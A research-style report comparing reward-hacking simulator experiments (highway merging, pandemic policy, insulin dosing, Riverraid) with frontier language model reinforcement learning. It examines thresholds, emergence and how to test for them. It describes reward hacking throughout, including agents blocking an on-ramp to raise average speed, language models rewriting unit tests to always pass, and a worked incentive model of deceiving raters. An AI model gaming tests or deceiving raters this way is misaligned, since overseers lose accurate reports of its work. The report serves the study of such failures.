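# Matching the settings of reward-hacking simulators to frontier AI training: model capacity, training time, and action and observation detail

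## What the simulator experiments varied and what they found

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by scoring its actions. The agent observes the state of an environment, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and then observes the next state. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase the rewards it receives. The rule by which the agent picks its actions is called the policy. In modern work, the policy is a neural network that takes in an observation and outputs a probability for each possible action.

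Researchers compare policies by their return, the reward that a policy collects on average over a whole attempt. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write the return of a policy π under a reward function R as

J(π, R) = (1 − γ) · E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

where R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over everything that can happen while the policy runs. The formula has a separate slot for the reward function, so one and the same policy can have a high return under one reward and a dismal return under another.

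Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they train the agent on a score they can measure, called the proxy reward. The true reward measures what the designers want. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that fail or harm the true objective, and an exploit is one way of doing so. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between the two rewards a proxy gap. In their view, reward hacking occurs whenever training shifts a policy towards outputs that score well on the proxy and worse on the true reward.

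Laidlaw and colleagues use a stricter test, which starts from a base policy such as ordinary human driving. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward across the situations that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking has occurred if an agent trained on that proxy gets a lower true return than the base policy. The correlation requirement excludes trivial cases, such as a proxy that is the negative of the true reward.

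By 2022 there were many anecdotes of reward hacking, but few researchers had asked how it changes as agents become more capable. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied this question using simulators of traffic, a pandemic, diabetes treatment and an Atari game. Its best-known finding is that, as their networks grew, some agents switched abruptly to behaviour that scored well but served the real goal badly. Whether large language models should show the same abruptness depends on exactly what the experiments varied and which of their features have a counterpart in the training of such models.

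### Four simulators and nine flawed rewards

In the traffic simulator, most cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which a car travels as fast as it can and brakes when it gets too close to the one ahead. The agent drives the rest. For each of these, it observes the position and speed of that car and of the cars directly in front and behind, and sets that car's acceleration. Pan and colleagues used two road layouts: a highway with an on-ramp, and a bottleneck where four lanes shrink to two and then to one.

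In the pandemic simulator, the agent is a policymaker in a town modelled on Austin, Texas. There are five stages of social distancing rules. Every day the agent sees test results, but never the true number of infections, and raises, lowers or keeps the current stage. The glucose simulator extends one that the US Food and Drug Administration approved for type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes the agent sees the last four hours of noisy glucose readings and insulin doses, and decides how much insulin to give. The Atari game is Riverraid, in which a plane flies up a river and shoots at enemies. The agent sees the raw pixels and has eighteen possible actions.

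Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxies for these four environments and sorted them into three types. A misweighted proxy includes the right terms but gives them the wrong weights, for instance by penalizing acceleration too little relative to commute time. An ontological error replaces the intended concept with another that seems to capture the same thing, such as using average speed instead of average commute time. An error of scope measures the right thing over too small an area. For example, a city that monitors only its highways may push congestion into side streets.

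| Simulator | Type of flaw | What the proxy does | Does true reward fall as the network grows? | Threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Underpenalises acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Underpenalises lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Replaces commute time with speed | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
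| Pandemic | Misweighting | Underpenalises health cost | No | No |
| Pandemic | Ontological | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Atari | Misweighting | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Atari | Ontological | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Ontological | Counts health risk and leaves out cost | Yes | No |

A threshold is a narrow range of a setting in which behaviour changes qualitatively and true reward falls sharply. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. In an essay from the same month, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, Steinhardt uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale, and "phase transition" only for sharp ones.

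Five of the nine cases showed misalignment, and four of those five had a threshold. Three of the four thresholds come from the traffic simulator, so the finding is narrower than the phrase "four environments" suggests. The true reward fell in one of the four cases of misweighting, three of the four ontological errors, and the only error of scope. With so few cases, this ranking of error types is only tentative.

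### Which setting varied in which simulator

Pan and colleagues varied four settings one at a time. They treat all four as ways of changing optimisation power, which they define as "the effective search space of policies the agent has access to". A bigger network can represent more policies, longer training lets the agent find more of them, finer control lets it carry out more of them, and better observations let it tell apart situations that would otherwise look alike.

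The four settings did not receive equal treatment, however.

| Setting | Where it varied | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network size | All nine proxies | Generally rises | Falls in five cases, abruptly in four |
| Training steps | Atari | Rises | Rises at first, then falls |
| Rounding of actions | Traffic | Roughly constant | Falls as actions become finer |
| Testing rate in the population | Pandemic | Roughly constant | Falls slightly as testing increases |

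In the main experiment, Pan and colleagues varied the size of the networks by changing their width (units per layer) and depth (number of layers). The number of parameters varied by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the simulator. Each agent has an actor network, which picks the actions, and a critic network, which estimates future reward and is used only during training. The two networks were always the same size.

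The researchers varied each of the remaining settings in one simulator, as a robustness check. In Atari, they trained an agent for more and more steps. The true reward favoured staying alive as long as possible while moving smoothly, and the proxy penalised jerky movement too little. In traffic, they kept the network size fixed and rounded each acceleration the agent chose to the nearest multiple of a number ε. If ε were 0.5, for example, an intended acceleration of 0.7 would become 0.5. A smaller ε gives the agent finer control. In the pandemic simulator, they increased the share of the population tested at random, which gives the agent a more accurate picture of the infection.

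All four thresholds therefore came from varying network size. The threshold column in the paper's results refers to a sudden shift "as model capacity increases", and the checks on training steps, action rounding and testing rate add no thresholds. In his blog summary, *early 2022 paper round up*, Steinhardt first reports that optimising the proxy "for longer, or with larger policy models" often lowers the true reward, and then adds that the drop is sometimes sudden. A reader would reasonably but mistakenly conclude that longer training had produced sudden drops too.

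In the checks on action rounding and testing rate, the proxy reward barely changed while the true reward fell. This is a weaker result than the main pattern, in which the proxy reward rose as the true reward fell, because the more capable agent gained almost no proxy reward. It found a different policy that scored about the same on the proxy but happened to be worse for the designers. This can happen when a proxy gives good and bad policies similar scores, even if no exploit would raise the proxy reward.

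In Atari, when the proxy gave smooth movement too little weight, the true reward fell with longer training. Larger networks showed no misalignment with what looks like the same flaw. The two results may not be strictly comparable, because the true reward is described slightly differently, as points in one place and survival in the other. Still, they are a reason not to assume that network size and training time are interchangeable just because both count as optimisation power.

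### The highway merge

In the traffic example, the true goal is a short average commute and the proxy is high average speed, which sounds like the same thing. According to Steinhardt's summary, the simulator's designers had suggested this proxy as the reward.

In an example with invented numbers, nine cars are on the highway and a tenth, driven by the agent, is on the on-ramp. If the agent merges, everyone has to slow down a little and all ten cars drive at 16 metres per second, so the mean speed is 16. If the agent stops on the ramp and stays there, the other nine can drive at 20 metres per second. The mean speed is then (9 × 20 + 0) / 10 = 18, so the proxy reward is higher than if the agent had merged.

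If each car has 4 kilometres to go, every trip takes 250 seconds when the tenth car merges. If the tenth car stops instead, the other nine trips take only 200 seconds each, saving 450 seconds in total. The average commute therefore exceeds 250 seconds once the tenth car has been on the road for more than 700 seconds. After 1,000 seconds the average is at least 280 seconds, and it keeps rising because the tenth car never arrives.

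In the simulator, agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks learned to stop their cars and never merge. This raised the average speed, because the highway cars greatly outnumber the cars on the ramp, but it made the average commute much longer.

The example also suggests why such a change might be abrupt. A compromise in which the tenth car merges at a crawl and slows all ten cars to 12 metres per second would score worse than a proper merge on both the proxy and the true reward. An agent therefore could not shift gradually from merging to blocking and would do one or the other. This is only a plausible reading of the merge case, and a sudden drop in a graph can have more ordinary causes.

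Laidlaw and colleagues later returned to the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators and again saw agents block the on-ramp. They trained each agent five times, changing only the random seed. In traffic, agents trained on the proxy reached a median true return of −57.4 thousand, compared with −2.3 thousand for a policy that imitated human driving and −0.9 thousand for agents trained on the true reward. The gaps were proportionally smaller in the pandemic simulator, with returns of −29.6 for the proxy, −12.3 for a policy that imitated hand-written and real government strategies, and −2.7 for the true reward.

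This confirms that the exploit exists and that agents find it repeatedly, but not the threshold, because Laidlaw and colleagues used one network size per simulator and tuned the training so that reward hacking would occur. The true return did change abruptly when they varied the strength of a penalty on the traffic agents for moving away from the human-like base policy. With distance measured by KL divergence, the median true return was −45.7 thousand at a strength of 0.0001 and −1.3 thousand at 0.00025, the next value they tried. With a different measure of distance, one intermediate strength gave a median of −1.35 thousand and a standard deviation of about 30 thousand across the seeds, which suggests that some of the five agents merged and others blocked the ramp. These results show the all-or-nothing character of the exploit under a setting that Pan and colleagues never varied.

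### The other simulators

In the pandemic simulator, the larger networks imposed strict rules earlier than the smaller ones. This kept intensive care units fairly empty and the average level of restrictions low, so the larger networks did well on both of the proxy's measures. The true reward also counts political cost, and strict rules are unpopular when the public sees few signs of disease. Whether this is reward hacking depends entirely on the political term, and some readers may think the larger networks simply governed better. Anyone who cites the pandemic threshold as an example of dangerous behaviour should mention that it depends on this term.

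In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, a "pacifist run", and the true reward was the usual game score. Larger networks did better on both the proxy and the true reward, even though the proxy seems badly wrong for a shooting game. They steered more skilfully, survived longer and collected points by passing checkpoints. A few agents exploited a simulator bug that leaves the plane hovering at the start of the level while the clock runs on. The paper does not link this exploit to any particular network size.

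Glucose is the only simulator that showed misalignment without a threshold. Its proxy is a medical measure of the patient's risk, while the true reward also includes the cost of treatment, since a poorer patient may prefer a cheaper plan. The true reward fell as the networks grew, but without a sudden qualitative change. This may be because the insulin dose can vary continuously, so there is no equivalent of the choice between merging and blocking. But Pan and colleagues trained the glucose agents with an algorithm that they used nowhere else, so the comparison cannot show whether the dose or the algorithm explains the difference.

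Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the glucose rewards, making the patient's health the true reward and using a proxy that prioritizes keeping insulin costs low. Both papers report reward hacking in the glucose simulator, but the agent neglects the patient in Laidlaw and colleagues' version and overspends in the other, so the two results should not be read as the same failure.

### How far the evidence reaches

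Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating visible trends is not enough to catch every case of reward hacking, because the true reward drops at a threshold with little prior warning. An engineer who had trained only the smaller traffic networks would have seen cars merge normally, with no sign that larger networks would produce cars that don't merge. They add that the proxy and the true reward were strongly and positively correlated in most of their cases, so checking the correlation beforehand would not have revealed the problem either.

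As a remedy, they suggest monitoring the policy itself. They propose a detection task, Polynomaly, in which a monitor uses one trusted policy of moderate quality to judge whether another policy is behaving aberrantly. They built the task for the traffic and pandemic simulators and provided some simple detectors as a baseline.

The conclusion that trends can mislead is sound, because a single real threshold is enough to show it. However, the experiments do not establish how common thresholds are. Each sweep consists of only a few trained policies, and a drop that looks vertical on the graph may span two neighbouring network sizes with nothing trained in between. The labels that separate acceptable policies from aberrant ones reflect one author's judgement.

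The networks in the simulator experiments were also much smaller than language models. In the same simulators, Laidlaw and colleagues used two layers of 128 units for the pandemic and four layers of 512 units, or roughly 800,000 parameters, for traffic. They also ran an experiment with a language model of 1.4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model but nearly two thousand times the size of the traffic network. Pan and colleagues argue that reward hacking will become more pronounced as the field adds resources, unless countermeasures are developed. Applying that prediction to language models means extrapolating a trend across several orders of magnitude and to a different kind of task.

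When the paper came out, a commenter on Steinhardt's summary wrote that it was still unclear whether such transitions happen in large systems in practice. The commenter suggested that in a sufficiently large and complex system, it may be hard for any single factor to dominate, and the changes may be smoother, but thought it could go either way.

### How developers make a frontier language model

This report compares the simulators with frontier models, the most capable large language models of their day. Developers train these models in stages, ending with reinforcement learning.

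In pretraining, the first phase, a neural network with billions of parameters or more learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text. This teaches it grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal about how people solve problems. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open family of models in unusual detail, splits this phase into pretraining proper, "midtraining" and a stage that extends the length of text the model can handle. Midtraining is generally a shorter round on more carefully chosen material.

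After pretraining, developers do supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good answers to a collection of prompts. *Olmo 3* then adds preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The model at the start of reinforcement learning is the starting policy. Developers can also skip steps, and *Olmo 3* includes runs that apply reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model. Pan and colleagues' agents had no earlier training comparable to pretraining.

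Reinforcement learning has two main forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and its score becomes the reward. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the current policy and a reference policy, to keep the model from drifting too far as training raises its score. In the other form, a program checks the result. Wang and colleagues give unit tests for code and automatic checkers for mathematics as examples. They point out that a program that checks only the final answer gives the same score to careful reasoning and to a lucky guess with an invented justification, even though such rewards look more objective.

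One step of training on a checkable task works roughly as follows. The model receives a prompt, such as a request to repair a faulty program, and makes many separate attempts. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. A checker runs the tests on every rollout and returns a score. If 4 of 16 rollouts pass (the numbers are again invented), the training algorithm makes what the model wrote in those 4 more probable and what it wrote in the other 12 less probable. The process then repeats with new prompts. RL compute is all the computation this takes, including generating the rollouts.

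The simulators' concepts fit this process fairly well. The policy is the language model, the state is the text so far, and an action is the next token. The proxy reward is whether the tests pass, and the true reward is whether the program now does what the user needed. If one of the 4 successful rollouts passed because the model rewrote a test to always succeed, that rollout earns the same score as a real repair, and the algorithm makes it more probable too. The exploit rate is the share of attempts that pass because of such a rewrite.

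In one respect, the simulators resemble frontier training more closely than they did in 2022. Laidlaw and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human feedback usually treats a model's whole response to a prompt as a single action, which is then scored. A traffic agent takes many actions in an environment that its earlier actions have changed. Language models that use tools over many turns are closer to the traffic agent, and in such tasks a small early change in behaviour can lead to a quite different outcome later.

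The settings an experimenter can vary have also changed. *SimHack* (2026), a method for predicting the onset of reward hacking before a training run begins, considers changes to a language model's reinforcement learning recipe one at a time: model size, number of rollouts, learning rate and prompt order. Of these, only model size has the same name as a setting that Pan and colleagues varied.

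## Deciding what a correspondence must preserve

Language models and traffic agents both have parameters, but this does not mean that a result about one applies to the other. Applying the simulator findings to frontier training requires a correspondence, which is a claim that a setting in a simulator and a quantity in frontier training play the same causal role. Even a sound correspondence may not reproduce the abrupt change that Pan and colleagues found, so it helps to distinguish three levels of success.

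| Level | What must hold in frontier training |
|---|---|
| Same causal role | Changing the quantity alone affects behaviour by the same route as the simulator setting |
| Same direction | Raising the quantity moves the true reward the same way as in the simulator |
| Same threshold | The true reward also falls within a narrow range, as behaviour changes in kind |

### Each level can hold without the next

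In the simulators, a wider network matters because it can represent more policies. A quantity in frontier training corresponds to width only if changing that quantity alone also changes which policies the model can represent. Comparing a small model from one developer with a large model from another is a poor test of this, because the models also differ in training data and many other ways.

"Same threshold" means that behaviour changes over a similarly narrow range in both settings, measured in a unit that means the same in each, such as doublings. The change need not happen at the same value, since nobody expects a language model to change its behaviour at the parameter count where a traffic agent stops merging.

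Even when two simulators share the same setting, in this case network size, a correspondence can hold at one level and fail at another. Larger networks found better ways to raise the proxy reward in both the traffic simulator and the "pacifist" version of Riverraid. But the true reward also rose in Riverraid, unlike in traffic, so network size played the same causal role in both while its effect on the true reward changed direction.

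The effect went in the same direction in the glucose simulator, but without the threshold. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. The larger networks prevented some emergencies but gave so much extra insulin that treatment cost more overall.

If reward hacking increases gradually with the size of a language model, that is evidence against the threshold, but not against the claim that larger models hack more.

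### A simple model of switching

*Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (Steinhardt, 2023) gives an example of how a gradual change in ability can produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose people rate a model's answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6, while a deceptive answer gets 6.5 if the rater misses the deception and 1 if the rater catches it. If deception succeeds with probability p, it earns 6.5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 5.5p on average, which is more than 6 once p exceeds about 91%. Raising the success rate from 90% to 92% therefore changes the behaviour that training favours from always being honest to always deceiving.

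The same idea can be written more generally. The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let k be a setting, measured in doublings. An honest policy earns a proxy reward of H, an exploit earns E, and both may depend on k. A perfect optimiser always uses whichever earns more, so it switches at the value of k where E passes H. A noisy optimiser sometimes picks the worse option, and uses the exploit with probability

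P(exploit) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(E − H)/T))

where T is the amount of noise. This is the two-option case of a standard rule for imperfect choice, the Boltzmann policy, which Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use as one way of varying how hard an agent optimises.

The probability of the exploit is 50% when E equals H, 10% when E − H is −2.2T, and 90% when E − H is +2.2T. The gap between the two rewards therefore has to change by about 4.4T for the exploit to go from rare to usual. Dividing 4.4T by the slope, which is how much E − H grows per doubling of k, gives the width of the transition in doublings of k.

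| Noise T | Slope per doubling | Width of the 10% to 90% range | Growth in k over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 doublings | 1.8-fold |
| 1 | 0.5 | 8.8 doublings | about 440-fold |

Pan and colleagues tried network sizes spanning roughly 7 to 13 doublings, depending on the simulator. On a graph of that width, the first row of the table would look like an abrupt change and the second like a gradual one, although the exploit, the rewards and the crossing point are identical. Whether a threshold still appears in language models therefore depends partly on how noisy their optimisation is.

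Variety among tasks has a similar effect. Steinhardt notes that the success rate of deception varies by input, so a model would start deceiving on some inputs before others. Even if the model switches abruptly on each prompt, its exploit rate over thousands of prompts can rise smoothly.

### Rescaling a setting and changing a second one

Suppose a language model needs 1,000 times as many parameters as a traffic agent to get the same effect. E then still passes H, but at a size about ten doublings larger, and the transition spans the same number of doublings as before. If each doubling in the simulator corresponds to three doublings in a language model, the transition becomes three times as wide. A perfect optimiser would still switch at a single point. The vastly larger size of language models is therefore a reason to expect the threshold at a different size, and perhaps a broader transition,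 but not a reason to expect no threshold.

A second quantity that changes along with k can remove the threshold. Suppose E starts 2 points below H and gains 0.5 per doubling while H stays fixed, so that E passes H after 4 doublings. If larger models are also better at honest work and H gains 0.3 per doubling, the gap closes by only 0.2 per doubling, so E passes H after 10 doublings and the transition is 2.5 times as wide. If H gains 0.5 or more per doubling, E never passes H.

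*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports experiments that come close to varying H directly. During reinforcement learning, two small language models solved tasks honestly for a while, then returned to hacking. On easier tasks, where honest work earned reward more often, Phi-4-mini-instruct did not return to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer tasks correctly, still did. Another experiment capped how many correct rollouts could count in each training step, at values from 50 down to 10. Lower caps made both models return to hacking earlier, even though the cap does not change the exploit.

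### How the true reward can rise and then fall

The crossing model treats the honest policy and the exploit as two ready-made options, but in practice training passes through many policies between them. Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why the true reward can rise for part of that path and then fall.

They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

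η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ · P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t)

A problem with two states and two actions gives four such numbers per policy. To get the policy's return, one multiplies each number by the reward for that action in that state and adds up the results. (This return differs from the earlier formula only by the constant factor 1 − γ.)

Each policy can be plotted as a point with these numbers as its coordinates. The points for all possible policies fill a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents, like a cube but often with many more dimensions. Its corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. A reward function is a direction in this space, and the further a policy lies in that direction, the higher its return.

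Training on a proxy roughly follows the route that raises the proxy reward fastest. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that on a flat map the proxy reward is x, the distance east, and the true reward is x − y, where y is the distance north. Training starts in the interior and heads due east, so each one-unit step raises both rewards by 1. It then reaches a wall, where each unit east also requires going two units north. Each such move still raises the proxy reward by 1 but changes the true reward by 1 − 2 = −1. If the wall required only half a unit north for each unit east, the true reward would keep rising.

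Karwowski and colleagues show that the true reward can fall along a wall only if the proxy makes a larger angle with the true reward than with the perpendicular to the wall. A proxy that points nearly the same way as the true reward is therefore safer. The path may hit many walls, and the risk grows as training continues.

This path bends without jumping, whereas jumps between corners come from changing the proxy. For any proxy, some corner of the polytope is a best policy. As the proxy's direction slowly rotates, the same corner stays best for a while, then a different corner suddenly becomes best. In their example with two states and two actions, Karwowski and colleagues observe that the policy "snaps to a different endpoint" once the angle between the proxy and the true reward passes a critical value.

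Longer training on a fixed proxy moves an agent along a path, which fits the Atari result, where the true reward rose and then fell without a reported threshold. A wider network or finer control changes which policies are available, and if a new policy scores slightly better on the proxy, the best-scoring policy could be very different from the previous one. This claim about networks and control extends the theory. Karwowski and colleagues solved small artificial problems, such as grids and trees, exactly and without neural networks. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, but that figure depends on how they randomly generated the rewards and is not an estimate for real training.

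### The dispute over sudden abilities

A model needs ability as well as incentive to use an exploit. For example, it can rewrite a test to always pass only if it can find and edit the test. If language models acquire abilities suddenly, they may therefore start using exploits suddenly too. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether abilities do appear suddenly.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of cases in which performance stayed near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rose sharply. On a test of short arithmetic problems, the rise came at 13 billion parameters in the GPT-3 family and at 68 billion in the LaMDA family. They warned that better data can lower the scale at which an ability appears, and that parameters and training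 compute usually grow together.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

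| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 70% | 3% | 3 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 97% | 74% | 0.3 |

In the middle column, the ability seems to appear suddenly, while the other two columns show steady progress. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed for BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language model tests, used one of two all-or-nothing scores. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the LaMDA models' answers to multiple-choice questions with a continuous measure, the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. With more test questions, they also found that small GPT-3 models did better than chance at arithmetic, which earlier tests had not detected. Their results do not rule out genuine emergence, as they note.

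Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation and thought it incomplete, because some jumps occur on classification tasks, which don't require getting a long answer exactly right. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) shows a different problem: a continuous measure can improve without any gain in ability. On questions with four options, a model that always gives option A 100% has a Brier score of 1.5 if the right answers are evenly spread. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, which is much better, although neither model uses the question at all. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that jumps remain on some tasks after a change of metric, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English.

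By late 2026, the dispute was not fully settled. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, the choice of metric explains some reported jumps, but researchers also see sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations.

The metric objection has little force against the simulator thresholds, because average commute time is a continuous measure. It matters more for language models, where the usual measure is the share of rollouts that use an exploit. A four-step exploit is like a four-token answer in that every part must succeed. If the chance of completing each step rises from 50% to 90%, the chance of completing all four rises from 6% to 66%. Such a jump may still be important, because if harm occurs only when the whole exploit succeeds, the all-or-nothing score tracks the harm better than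 a per-step score does.

### What different random seeds reveal

Another reply concerns the luck of the random seed, which determines, among other things, a network's initial weights. Most studies of scale train only one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small language models on addition with hundreds of seeds and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one that had learned the general method and one that had not. As size increased, the most common result jumped, but the share of successful models rose gradually.

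Zhao and colleagues found the same split in larger models. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, reset part of the last layers at random in 80 different ways, and continued training on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. The smaller models split into a group that learned the answer format and a group that never did, while the larger models learned it consistently. The two groups remained under a continuous measure of error, so the scoring did not create them.

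These results partly support both sides. The jumps are real, because each model either has the skill or lacks it, but the size at which a jump appears on a graph with one model per size is partly chance. Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt change in the whole distribution. In the addition task, successful models first appeared at a depth of three layers, a minimum capacity well below the size at which most seeds succeeded.

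An average exploit rate of 50% could come from ten models that each use the exploit half the time, or from five that always use it and five that never do. Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic agents seem to have split the second way at one penalty strength.

### Jumps during a run and jumps between models

A graph of exploit rate against training steps shows how one model changes, while a graph of exploit rate against model size compares separately trained models. Pan and colleagues' thresholds all come from the second kind of graph, so a steep rise in exploit rate during a single run does not confirm them.

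The two can be related, however. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined saved copies of Pythia language models from throughout training, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task the model had to continue a repeated sequence. The probability of the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply at a step that varied from seed to seed. This rise came earlier on average in larger models. All ten seeds succeeded at the two largest sizes, but some of the smaller models never did.

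The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens it draws on. When the researchers copied the new patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability.

A jump in skill between model sizes can therefore appear only because training stopped. If a small model would learn a skill at step 200,000 and a large one at step 100,000, stopping both at step 143,000, where the Pythia runs end, makes the skill seem to require the larger model. With longer runs, the small model would learn it too. Any claim of a size threshold should include how long each model trained.

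Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, offer a theory of jumps during reinforcement learning. It describes an idealised learner that weighs the return of a policy against its complexity. With few attempts to learn from, the learner favours a simple policy with a lower return, and with many it favours a complex policy with a higher one. The switch comes at the number of attempts n* that satisfies

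n* / log n* = (difference in complexity) / (difference in return)

With invented values of 10 for the difference in complexity and 0.1 for the difference in return, n* is about 650. Halving the difference in return raises n* to about 1,460. In a small maze where a simulated mouse learns to find cheese, the return rose in sudden steps during individual runs, and the researchers' measure of complexity rose with it. It is still unclear how closely ordinary training follows the idealised learner. Elliott and colleagues note that changing the prior, the weight the learner gives each policy before it sees any data, can delay a switch or eliminate it. The nearest counterpart in a language model is the starting policy, so this is another case where a second quantity can remove a threshold.

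A sudden rise in hacking during a run may also follow more gradual changes. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a training run in which reasoning about the exploit passed a fixed level at about step 103 and sustained hacking began at about step 164.

### Testing a claimed threshold

Four tests help to tell a real threshold from chance, coarse sampling or an effect of the scoring.

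| Test | Mistake it guards against | Evidence for the simulator thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Fine spacing of the setting | A gradual change that looks sudden because few values were tried | 10 to 23 policies per task in the detection benchmark |
| Repeated seeds | A lucky or unlucky model that looks like a trend | None described |
| A continuous measure beside the pass/fail one | A jump created by all-or-nothing scoring | The true reward is continuous |
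| Inspection of behaviour | More of the same behaviour, or failed training, taken for a new policy | Pan and colleagues inspected policies on both sides of the jumps |

The spacing between model sizes limits how narrow a transition an experiment can detect. The two largest GPT-3 models available to Schaeffer and colleagues had 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. These are 4.7 doublings apart, so a jump between them could be steep or gradual. Ten sizes spread evenly over three orders of magnitude would be 1.1 doublings apart, close enough to distinguish the two rows of the crossing model. Pan and colleagues' benchmark has at least ten policies per task, but it leaves out those the labeller found ambiguous, which are the ones that would show a gradual transition.

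Running even a few seeds at each model size helps a good deal. If half of all seeds lead to the exploit at a given size, a single run cannot reveal the split, whereas five runs would all agree only about 6% of the time. Chance may partly explain the sizes at which Pan and colleagues saw thresholds, although it is a less likely explanation when the models on each side of a jump consistently behave alike.

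A continuous measure also reveals exploits that are too rare to show up in a small sample. If a model uses an exploit in 0.5% of rollouts, a test of 100 rollouts has a 61% chance of finding none. The exploit would then seem to appear suddenly once it became common enough to notice. An experimenter can avoid this by running more rollouts, or by measuring the probability the model assigns to a known exploit.

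Researchers cannot tell from numbers alone whether behaviour has changed in kind. A traffic agent that merges clumsily and one that refuses to merge may produce equally long average commutes, so researchers have to watch the cars to tell them apart. With language models, they have to read the rollouts on both sides of a jump to check whether the model has started to use a new exploit, uses an old one more often, or has stopped producing working code.

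## Matching network width to parameter count

A language model's parameter count is an imperfect match for the simulators' network size, because size limits different things in the two cases. The match looks closer than it is because both numbers measure the size of a neural network, and Pan and colleagues describe their own sweeps in parameters.

### What width limits in a network trained from scratch

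Each unit in a layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its own weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A layer with more units can respond to more features of a situation, so a wider network can represent more complicated policies.

Two neighbouring layers of n units have n² weights between them, so doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters. Doubling the width of Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic network, for example, would increase its parameter count from about 800,000 to about 3.1 million. A threshold that spans one doubling of width therefore spans about two doublings of parameter count.

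A traffic agent starts with random weights. Its network must be large enough to represent the policy it ends up with, and training must find that policy. Width helps with both, since wider networks are often easier to train, and the simulator experiments do not separate the two effects. Even a small network could probably represent braking on a ramp, so the smaller traffic agents may have had enough capacity for the exploit but not found it during training.

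Even a modest pretrained model with billions of parameters can usually rewrite a test so that it always passes if a user asks it to. Because the model can already represent this exploit, reinforcement learning only has to make it more common when nobody asks for it. Size could still be a limit for an exploit that needs long planning or rare knowledge. In general, though, larger models behave differently because they learned more in pretraining, not because smaller models lack the capacity to represent the exploit. The causal role of parameter count is therefore only loosely similar to that of width.

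### Total, active and changed parameters

Parameter count is ambiguous for many current models. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, but a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token. The total count limits how much the model can store, and the active count limits how much it can compute at each step. The main sweeps described below use dense models, where the two counts are equal, so they cannot show which one matters for reward hacking.

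A third candidate is the number of parameters that reinforcement learning changes. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning or preference tuning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters stayed the same to within 0.00001, compared with only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. In two cases, repeating the training with every parameter outside the changed subset frozen produced almost exactly the same model.

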